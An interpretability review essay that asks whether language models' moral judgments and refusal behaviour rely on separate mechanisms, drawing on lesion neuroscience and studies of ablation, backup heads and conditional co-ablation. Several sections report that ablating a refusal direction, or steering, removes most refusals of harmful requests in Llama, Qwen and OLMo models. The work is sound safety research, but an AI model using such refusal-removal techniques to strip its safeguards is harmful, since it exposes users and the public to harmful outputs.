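According to *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, monkeys that lose part of the primary visual cortex can't detect spots of light in the corresponding part of the visual field at first, but they can within a month or two. Damage to only the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, doesn't impair detection. Damage to both causes complete blindness in the part of the visual field that both lesions affect. Researchers couldn't have learned how much the colliculus can contribute from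 either lesion alone.

Researchers can spot a hidden contribution with little extra work by running patching in both directions. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, did this for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. When they replaced the output of one name mover with the output it produces on a sentence containing three unrelated names, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 0.29. Then they started from the sentence with unrelated names and copied in the head's original output, which raised the difference by 2.58. In the second test no other head was supplying the right name, so the head's full effect was visible.

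Restoring components one at a time can also miss some that matter. Nine heads in the circuit detect that a name has appeared twice or pass that information on, and restoring one of them alone does little because it needs the others. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by the effect of removal, these nine were among the top 26. When they ranked the heads by the effect of restoration, eight of the nine dropped out of the top 26. A component that has little effect in both tests could still matter in combination with others, but a large effect in either test is enough to show that a "spared" task can use it.

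### When more damage does less harm

The proof that a single shared resource can't produce a crossover assumes that losing more of the resource never raises a score. Compensation can break this assumption, because later components sometimes overcorrect, and the model then scores higher than it did before the ablation.

A larger ablation can do less harm than a smaller one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The larger ablation did less harm on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is ablated, they push the model toward the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

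Neurologists know similar cases. *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* describes experiments on cats in which a cortical lesion disrupted visual attention and a second lesion, in the superior colliculus, restored it. One explanation is that the second lesion removes inhibition from a region that the first had left suppressed. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) also found paradoxical effects in an artificial network, and suggests they may be common because a simple and widespread pattern of connections can produce them.

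To see what this does to the argument, suppose that one ablation removes a set of components C, and another removes C together with a further set R. The numbers are invented:

| Removed | Judgment | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 80 |
| C and R | 60 | 50 |

These scores cross over even though the second ablation removed everything the first did. Judgment was better after the second ablation because R, like the 118 heads, harms judgment when C is missing. Someone who didn't know which components had been removed would wrongly infer that the second ablation spared something judgment needs that the first had removed.

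An ablation can also damage one task more than another because it gives them different doses, of the kind that Ahmad and colleagues measured. Suppose a neuron signals harm equally well in both tests, but is generally more active when the model reads requests than when it reads questions. A researcher sets it to 4, its average on the questions:

| | Activity if harmful | Activity if harmless | Dose on a harmful prompt |
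|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment questions | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Requests | 9 | 5 | −1.5 |

On the questions, this removes the neuron's signal. On harmful requests, it reverses the signal and makes it 1.5 times as strong, because 4 is lower than the neuron's normal activity on a harmless request. On harmless requests, the dose is +1.5, which strengthens the correct signal and could raise the score. The dose also becomes larger in magnitude as the gap between the neuron's activity on harmful and harmless requests shrinks. If those activities were 7.5 and 6.5, the dose on a harmful request would be −6.

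The neuron contributes to both tasks, but this ablation would probably damage behavior more. Ablating another neuron, one with higher activity on the questions, could do the reverse, and the two results together would look like a double dissociation. The researcher can avoid this by using a separate midpoint for each kind of prompt, 4 for the questions and 7 for the requests, so that the dose is zero on both.

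### Conditional co-ablation

If a backup may be hiding a component's contribution, the obvious remedy is to remove the backup as well. But a model has far too many combinations of components to try them all. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, narrow the search by starting from a set of components whose removal a researcher wants to understand, which they call the primary set. They ablate every other component twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already gone, and compare the effects:

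score = effect with the primary set removed − effect in the intact model

A backup should have a high score, because it matters more once the primary set is removed. A component that is important in both conditions, or in neither, should score near zero. The "effect" is the squared change in the model's logits, weighted so that changes to likely tokens count for more. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, because it leaves the probabilities the same.

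Gong and colleagues prove that a method confined to the intact model can miss a backup completely. Their proof uses a small artificial model whose output is

*z* = *z*₀ + [*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*]*w*

where *w* is the change in the logits that favors the right answer. The value of *q* is 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and *b* is the activity of the backup, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 if someone ablates it. The model also contains an irrelevant component *n*, with the same activity as the backup, that doesn't appear in the formula.

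In the intact model, *q* is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* is. Ablating either the backup or *n* therefore changes nothing. Small changes in their activity also have no effect, so methods based on gradients can't distinguish them. A ranking that uses only each component's activity, gradient and separate ablation effect must therefore give the two the same score. Once the primary set is removed, the bracket equals *b*. Ablating the backup then eliminates *w*, while ablating *n* still does nothing.

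The proof covers only those three measurements. Other information from the intact model can reveal a backup. Gong and colleagues found that ranking heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the primary heads identified the known backups in GPT-2 Small nearly as well as their own method did. But ablating the heads chosen by this ranking matched the effect of ablating the known backups less closely than ablating the heads chosen by their method.

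Their main test used the indirect object task, with the three name movers as the primary set and the eight backup name movers as the heads to find. In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 2.57. The table shows how far different ablations reduced this margin:

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
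| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone did little damage, but removing both did 1.9 times as much as expected from the separate effects. This is a real but less extreme case of the pattern in the example with J and J′. With all eleven heads removed, the margin was still 1.27, about half its original value. Something else may still be compensating even after the known backups are removed.

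Conditional co-ablation ranked the eight backups above most of the other 133 candidate heads. Its ranking score was 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best of the standard attribution methods that Gong and colleagues ran on the intact model alone scored 0.665. When they ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the three name movers, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

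They also checked whether the heads they had found were compensating for the ablation. With the name movers ablated, they fixed the outputs of the eight top-ranked heads at their values in the intact model, so these heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they did the same to eight random heads.

### What the method can miss

The researcher has to supply the primary set, and mistakes in it lower the ranking score. Adding one head from outside the circuit reduced the score to 0.92, and adding four reduced it to 0.74. Someone studying judgment and behavior would have no established circuit to start from, only the components identified in an earlier ablation.

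Only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads in the ranking. This may be partly because the list of known backups is inaccurate. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, three of the four that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so on this evidence they are ordinary contributors. Another head on the list does behave like a backup, since its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. GPT-2 Small is the only model with such a list. Gong and colleagues therefore also compared their scores with direct measurements of repair for four kinds of head in GPT-2 Small. The rank correlation averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in 11 of 12 tests.

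Their main experiments also cover only attention heads, while much of the compensation in larger models comes from feed-forward neurons. And because the score increases with growth in the size of an effect, it can miss compensation by a component that works against the behavior in the intact model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured one of the negative name movers, which lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model and raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are ablated. This change of about 1.5 in the model's favor is far more than any of the backups provides, but a score of this kind would rank the head near the bottom because its effect has become smaller.

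A researcher could still use the method to check the cells of the opening table where performance survived. She would take the components removed in ablation 1 as the primary set, rank the others by how much more they matter to behavior once that set is gone, and then ablate the set together with the highest-ranked components. In the example with X and Y, ablating the backup for behavior alone doesn't lower performance, and ablating X alone lowers it by 4 points, but ablating both lowers it by 40. A drop that large would show that ablation 1 had spared behavior only because something else took over. If behavior stayed at 91, the case for a real dissociation would be stronger, though not conclusive, since the method may have missed the backup.

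### Whether a backup belongs to the same system

If judgment survives an ablation because a backup has taken over, we could say either that the judgment system still works, or that the ablation destroyed it and another system now produces the judgments.

Neuropsychologists face the same choice when patients recover. *Object Naming After Thalamic Damage* distinguishes redundancy from degeneracy. In redundancy, a structure has more neurons than a task requires, and the surviving ones are enough. In degeneracy, structurally different circuits can support the same function. Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) give reading aloud as an example of degeneracy in *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*. A person who can no longer recognize whole words may still be able to sound out regular ones from their spelling. The two routes may share undamaged parts, such as those that control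 speech.

Sajid and colleagues simulated a system for repeating spoken words that had a preferred route and a less practiced alternative. When they disconnected the preferred route completely, the alternative took over. Partial damage to both routes had a much worse long-term effect, in part because the model could not easily determine which route to use. The simulated patients could also relearn, so only the immediate switch between routes applies to an ablated language model.

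Recovery may also draw on capacity that a healthy brain keeps turned down. *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants* compares this to a car engine that shuts off some of its cylinders when it doesn't need full power, though we would still call those cylinders part of the engine. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are similar in one respect. Rushing and Nanda found that they sometimes move names even when no heads have been ablated. They also depend on the same earlier heads to identify the right name, so they are better described as spare capacity for the last step than as a second system for the whole task.

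A component that never acts in the intact model is a harder case. We can leave it out when explaining how the model normally reaches its verdicts, but we have to include it when working out what it would take to stop the model from producing them. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* notes that, because of degeneracy, there may be no brain area that is both necessary and sufficient for a given function. Similarly, if we defined the judgment system as the components necessary for judgment, a model with enough backups might have no judgment system.

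A better way to test whether judgment and behavior are separate is to identify everything that can sustain each one, including backups, and then check whether either can survive the loss of everything that sustains the other. By this test, J and J′ are separate from B and B′. In the example with X and Y, removing everything that sustains judgment means removing X and Y themselves, which also eliminates most of behavior.

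The backup for judgment could also be the mechanism for behavior. A model might normally assess harm separately for its verdicts and its actions. If ablation removes the assessment behind its verdicts, later layers might instead use whether the model is about to refuse, and answer "harmful" if it is. Verdicts would stay accurate on ordinary requests, and the ablation would seem to have missed the judgment mechanism. But when the intact model calls a request harmful and carries it out anyway, the ablated model would call it harmless, because its verdicts would now follow its actions.

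## Ablation results on moral judgment and refusal

Filling in the opening table requires two ablations, one of what a model's verdicts depend on and one of what its behavior depends on, with both verdicts and behavior measured after each. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have done parts of this, mostly in different models.

### The heads behind evaluative verdicts

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched for the attention heads that moral verdicts depend on. They studied 14 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each test used two phrases that differ by at most a few words, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground", each followed by "is morally". Each phrase's score was the total probability that the next word would be one of 14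 approving words, minus the total for 14 disapproving words. The gap between the two scores shows how much more favorably the model judges the better act.

Liga and colleagues used interchange patching on 73 moral pairs to pick the ten heads in each model whose effects on moral pairs most clearly exceeded their effects on neutral ones, such as Paris weather in summer and in winter. These heads might have responded to moral content, to evaluation of any kind, or just to the word "morally". To find out which, the researchers wrote new pairs and kept the 227 that five annotators classified as intended. The difference was moral in 80 pairs. In 107, it concerned another standard, such as manners or prudence (inspecting a tent before a camping trip, or forgetting it). The remaining 40 did not concern anyone's conduct.

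They measured the effect of every head on every pair and calculated what share of the total came from the chosen ten. The share was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), and the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. They even mattered for phrases about good and bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle. The heads therefore seem to serve evaluation in general, as we would expect of a system for evaluative judgment, which should also judge rudeness and bad planning.

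When the researchers replaced the outputs of the ten heads with their averages, the gap shrank by a median of 23 percent on moral pairs and 28 percent on the other norms. They also tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from the public ETHICS benchmark, half labeled acceptable, such as "I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people", and half labeled unacceptable. The ablation removed 37 to 39 percent of the difference between the two groups' average scores, depending on the prompt, while ablating ten random heads removed 1 to 3 percent.

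The verdicts became weaker, but few can have reversed. If an acceptable act scores 0.50 and an unacceptable one −0.50, shrinking both by 38 percent gives 0.31 and −0.31, and the model still ranks them correctly. Liga and colleagues also calculated the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable scenario outscores a randomly chosen unacceptable one. With one of the three prompts, the median across models fell from 0.90 to 0.86, and it fell by similar amounts with the other two. The impairment is much milder than in the opening example.

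The verdicts also depend on more than these ten heads. Ablating the ten heads with the largest shares instead removed a median of 41 percent of the moral gap. The direct effects of the original ten added up to only about 2 percent of the difference between approving and disapproving words, so those heads work mostly through later components, some of which may have compensated when the heads were ablated.

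### Whether the same heads affect conduct

Liga and colleagues state that they did not measure behavior. They also gave the instruction-tuned models plain text without the usual chat format, so the models were completing sentences rather than answering a user. We know how the ablation affected verdicts, but not whether the ablated models would still have refused harmful requests.

In the test that came closest to measuring behavior, they showed a model both phrases of a pair as options A and B, followed by "I choose Option", and compared the logits of "A" and "B". Neither the prompt nor the answer contained a word such as "good" or "wrong". The intact models chose the better act in a median of 90 percent of pairs.

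Ablating the ten heads removed a median of 24 percent of the preference for the better act on moral pairs, compared with 5 percent for random heads. However, the ten heads did more damage than all 20 random sets in only 6 of the 14 models. On the ETHICS scenarios, they did so in 10 to 13 models. In two of the instruction-tuned models, the preference grew after the ablation.

In some models, then, the same heads seem to support both stated verdicts and choices, which counts against separate systems if we treat these choices as behavior. The result is unclear in the other models, because an ablation may still have affected the choice even if its effect didn't exceed that of every random set. Choosing between two phrases has no consequences, so it is much closer to giving an opinion than to refusing a request.

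### Steering toward harm and toward refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied refusal in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The software around a chat model adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to mark where the reply should begin. The researchers compared the residual stream at the last token of the request with that at the last added token.

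Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers looked at harmful requests that a model had carried out and harmless requests that it had refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" (a strangle is a way of trading stock options). The vectors at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the added tokens grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse it.

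Zhao and colleagues took the difference between group averages at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. They then steered the models by adding one or the other to the residual stream. This tests whether a signal is enough to produce an effect, whereas ablation tests whether the effect depends on it.

When the researchers added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, Llama 3 refused up to 94 percent of them. With the refusal direction, the figure was 100 percent. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. The researchers suggest that models use the harmfulness signal to decide whether to refuse, but that the signal is not always enough to cause a refusal.

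To measure the model's verdict on harm, the researchers added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harmfulness direction changed both the verdict and the behavior, while the refusal direction seemed to change only the behavior.

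The second half of that result is less secure because every prompt used "Certainly" to mean harmful and "No" to mean harmless, and "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal. If the refusal direction also made a request seem harmful, its push toward "No" could hide the change. One sign of this problem is that steering harmless requests away from refusal tended to produce "Certainly", though greater willingness to help should not make a request seem more dangerous. Swapping the two words in half of the trials would have separated the verdict from the wording.

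The researchers also steered different tokens in the two conditions. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole input because that direction had little effect otherwise.

The wording problem does not affect the finding about the harmfulness direction, since "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal. But the finding may not hold in every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran the same kind of test and found that the harm direction changed 33 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. It changed 23 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers at first, but none in a later test that added vectors of matched size and included random directions as a control.

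### Judgment and refusal in series

The simplest account of the steering results is a series with two stages. The model first assesses how harmful a request is. Its verdict depends on that assessment, and so does its refusal, but refusing also requires a later stage that turns the assessment into a decision. Ablating each stage should have these effects:

| Ablated | Verdicts about harm | Refusals |
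|---|---|---|
| Assessment of harm | Impaired | Impaired |
| Refusal stage | Spared | Impaired |

The second row is a single dissociation, with intact verdicts and impaired refusals. If refusal depends on an earlier assessment of harm, the opposite pattern should not occur, because destroying the assessment would also deprive the refusal stage of its input. The dominant theory of memory in the 1960s also described stages in series, and it could not explain patient K.F., who had impaired short-term memory but intact long-term memory. The equivalent in a language model would be a model that can no longer tell which requests are harmful when asked, but still refuses the right ones.

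An ablation could produce a similar result if it affected only the output stage for verdicts. The internal representation would still be intact, so a researcher who found impaired verdicts with normal refusals should check whether the residual stream still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

Partial damage to the assessment could also affect verdicts before refusals if the judgment test is harder than the refusal test. A model with such damage may still refuse to explain how to make a poison but give the wrong verdict on a borderline favor to a friend.

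Refusal may also have triggers that bypass the assessment of harm. When Llama 3 refused to explain how to strangle options, it was probably responding to the word "strangle", because its internal representations of refused harmless requests, measured at the end of the request, generally grouped with those of other harmless requests. If alarming words alone can cause a refusal, a model could lose its assessment of harm and still refuse most harmful requests, since many contain such words. Testing the ablated model on harmful requests in neutral language, and on harmless requests with alarming words, would show whether it was still responding to harm.

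Ablating the assessment is also harder than it appears from the table. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between types of harm, while refusal directions are very similar. In Qwen2, steering with the reversed direction for hate, harassment and violence changed the verdict on all the requests in that category. The average direction across categories changed the verdict on 52 percent of them, and the direction for political campaigning on 32 percent. Removing one average direction could therefore leave much of the model's recognition of harm in place.

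### Verdicts after ablating the refusal direction

Reblitz-Richardson tested the second row of the series table by ablating a refusal direction in three chat models. Each model also judged 48 moral scenarios before and after the ablation by choosing between fixed answers.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Correct moral judgments |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
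| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

The paper reports OLMo-3's judgment score after ablation as 73 percent in the main text and 79 percent in an appendix, probably from separate runs. With 48 scenarios, these scores correspond to 35 and 38 correct answers, compared with 36 before the ablation. The paper gives the lower score alongside a fall in refusals from 25 percent to zero on a set that included borderline requests, and the higher score in its comparison of the three models. Either way, the score changed by only one or two answers, so the ablation left judgment largely intact.

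Qwen lost three correct answers, which was within the range that random ablations produced. Llama lost seven, but ablating random directions of the same size or a direction for the assistant's tone of voice left its score at about 75 percent. Llama's loss of judgment therefore came specifically from removing the refusal direction.

OLMo-3 and Qwen show the single dissociation expected if judgment and refusal operate in series. The effect on refusal was nearly as large as possible. The evidence that judgment survived is weaker, because a score near 75 percent on 48 scenarios has a standard error of about six points, which could hide a modest impairment.

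The two tests also differed in content, since the judgment test used short moral scenarios and the refusal test used requests about things like fraud and dangerous chemicals. Reblitz-Richardson did not ask the ablated models whether those requests were harmful, so the ablation may have removed their recognition of harmful requests without changing their judgment of other people's conduct. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by putting their question after each request, and researchers could easily do the same with an ablated model.

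Llama shows the opposite single dissociation when the ablation is weaker. At half strength, its judgment score fell by 8.3 points (interval 2 to 17), or four of 48 scenarios, while it still refused 90 percent of harmful requests. A strict series doesn't predict this result, though partial damage combined with a harder judgment test could explain it.

### What refusal depends on in OLMo-3 and Llama

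To find out why OLMo-3 can lose refusal but keep judgment, Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching to examine what information each depends on. The patching was done between matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Copying all of the internal content from the run on one request into the run on the other moved signals along both the refusal direction and a direction that separates approving from disapproving judgments.

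The next step was to copy only the part of the content that lay in a moral subspace, built from the differences between moral and neutral sentences. The transfer is the fraction of the full effect that this smaller patch reproduces:

transfer = effect of copying the subspace / effect of copying everything

In one test, copying everything moved the refusal signal by 0.0833 and copying a moral subspace moved it by 0.0282, a transfer of 0.34. In the main experiment, called a rank sweep, the subspace grew from one direction to 16:

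| Moral directions copied | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Larger subspaces account for more of the effect on judgment, but their effect on refusal stops growing after three directions. Copying a single harm direction gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, at least as much as any of the moral subspaces. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on recognizing harm, while judgment also depends on a wider range of moral content.

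The difference between the judgment and refusal columns is less certain than it looks in the table. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs of requests, 23 in the original run and 19 in a replication. At 16 directions, the interval for refusal runs from 0.13 to 0.41. The paper gives no interval for the gap between judgment and refusal at each size. In a related comparison using a moral subspace of three directions, the gap was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Since that interval includes zero, judgment and refusal might depend on this subspace equally. Reblitz-Richardson had calculated in advance that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The replication reused the original judgment pairs, so it retested only refusal.

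Both columns measure internal signals, not verdicts or refusals. There is little behavior to compare them with in OLMo-3, which refused only about 17 percent of the most serious requests in a set graded by the harm the user intended.

Other measurements are consistent with the claim that OLMo-3's refusals depend little on its broader moral understanding. On borderline requests, the intact model complied with a probability of 0.77 when it had understood the moral content and 0.73 when it had not. If that understanding contributed to refusal, it should have made the model less likely to comply.

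Moral judgment and refusal also developed at different times. OLMo-3's moral directions before chat training have a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with those in the finished model, compared with 0.155 for refusal. We would expect this if training added a refusal stage to a model that could already assess harm, but separate systems could also develop at different times.

If the sweep is right, ablating the moral directions other than harm in OLMo-3 should impair the model's verdicts about honesty or fairness without changing its refusals. That would be the missing dissociation, and together with the ablation of the refusal direction, it would give a double dissociation in one model.

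Even this might not separate judgment from behavior, because the refusals would depend on harm and the verdicts on other things. The researcher would also have to ask the model whether the requests were harmful. If its verdicts on harm survived along with the refusals, she would have separated harm from the rest of morality rather than judgment from behavior.

Llama appears to be organized differently. At layer 12 of 32, copying the moral subspace gave a transfer of 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, while copying the harm direction alone gave 0.59 for refusal. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on much the same moral content as its judgments, which may be why ablating the refusal direction impaired both. In OLMo-3, copying the moral subspace at the same layer gave 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a smaller gap than in the rank sweep.

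Removing the refusal direction left judgment intact in OLMo-3 but impaired it in Llama. The angle between the refusal and judgment directions would not have revealed this difference, because they are nearly perpendicular in both models, with a cosine similarity of 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama where the reply begins. Directions can be nearly perpendicular even when the computations they belong to depend on each other.

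### A crossover between two models

Put the full ablation of OLMo-3 next to the half-strength ablation of Llama, and the results look like the double dissociation in the opening table:

| Ablation | Correct moral judgments | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, half strength | 75% → 67% | 90% → 90% |
| OLMo-3-7B, full strength | 75% → 73% or 79% | 57.5% → 0% |

The ablation in the first row impairs moral judgment and spares refusal, and the one in the second row does the reverse. But to infer separate systems from this, we have to assume universality, meaning that the two models were organized alike before ablation. The patching results are evidence that they were not. Refusal seems to depend mainly on harm in OLMo-3 and on broad moral content in Llama.

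Both rows also come from ablating a refusal direction, so the contrast between them may come from a difference between the models rather than between judgment and behavior. Similarly, if switching off breaker 3 cuts power to the oven but not the lights in one house, and to the lights but not the oven in another, then the houses are wired differently. It doesn't follow that the oven and lights have separate circuits in either house, because another breaker in the first house, for example, might control both.

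Each model's results can also be explained without separate systems. A series accounts for OLMo-3's results, and a single resource would be enough to explain Llama's. Llama scored 75 on judgment and 90 on refusal when intact, 67 and 90 with ablation at half strength, and 60 and 47.5 at full strength. Neither score rises as the ablation gets stronger, so the three points lie on one curve that levels off at the top. Judgment may decline steadily as the resource shrinks, while refusal behaves like the well-practiced tasks that Bates and colleagues described.

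### Which cells one model has filled

Reblitz-Richardson came closest to the complete design in a further experiment on OLMo-3, which ablated the judgment direction and the refusal direction separately and measured both judgment and refusal after each ablation. The experiment used 120 judgment questions, 100 harmful requests and a different ablation procedure.

| Direction ablated | Correct moral judgments | Harmful requests refused |
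|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 62% |
| Judgment | 75.8% | 74% |
| Refusal | 75.0% | 78% |

Removing the judgment direction did not impair judgment, but it led the model to refuse 12 more requests. Removing the refusal direction led the model to refuse 33 requests that it had previously carried out and to carry out 17 that it had previously refused. Refusals therefore rose by only 16, although half of the model's decisions changed. Removing random directions did not change any decisions.

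The verdicts may have survived because they don't depend on the judgment direction, even though it distinguishes approval from disapproval. Or later components may have compensated, which co-ablation could test. The 12 new refusals suggest some link between judgment and behavior, but Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the ablation removed moral information that refusal uses or just disturbed something close to the refusal direction.

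For each of the three models, the table below gives the best result on each half of the double dissociation. Ablation numbers match those in the opening table.

| Model | 1: judgment impaired? | 1: behavior spared? | 2: judgment spared? | 2: behavior impaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | No | No, refusals rose | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Not shown | Not measured | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes, by 8 points | Yes | No | Yes, by about half |

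OLMo-3 and Qwen show the second half of the double dissociation, and Llama shows a small version of the first half. None of the three models shows all four results the pattern requires.

The chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were also among the 14 models in which Liga and colleagues ablated their evaluation heads. When they ablated the heads only at the last token of the prompt, Llama lost 12 percent of its preference for the better act with the word "morally" and 16 percent without it. Qwen lost at most 2 percent.

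To look for the missing results, a researcher could ablate those heads throughout the prompt, in the chat format, and give the model harmful and harmless requests, asking it on some trials whether the request is harmful and letting it respond on others. Ablating the refusal direction in Qwen has already eliminated refusals with little effect on judgment, so the double dissociation would be complete if ablating the heads made Qwen's verdicts much less accurate but left its refusals normal. If refusals failed too, that would support a series arrangement, in which refusal depends on judgment.
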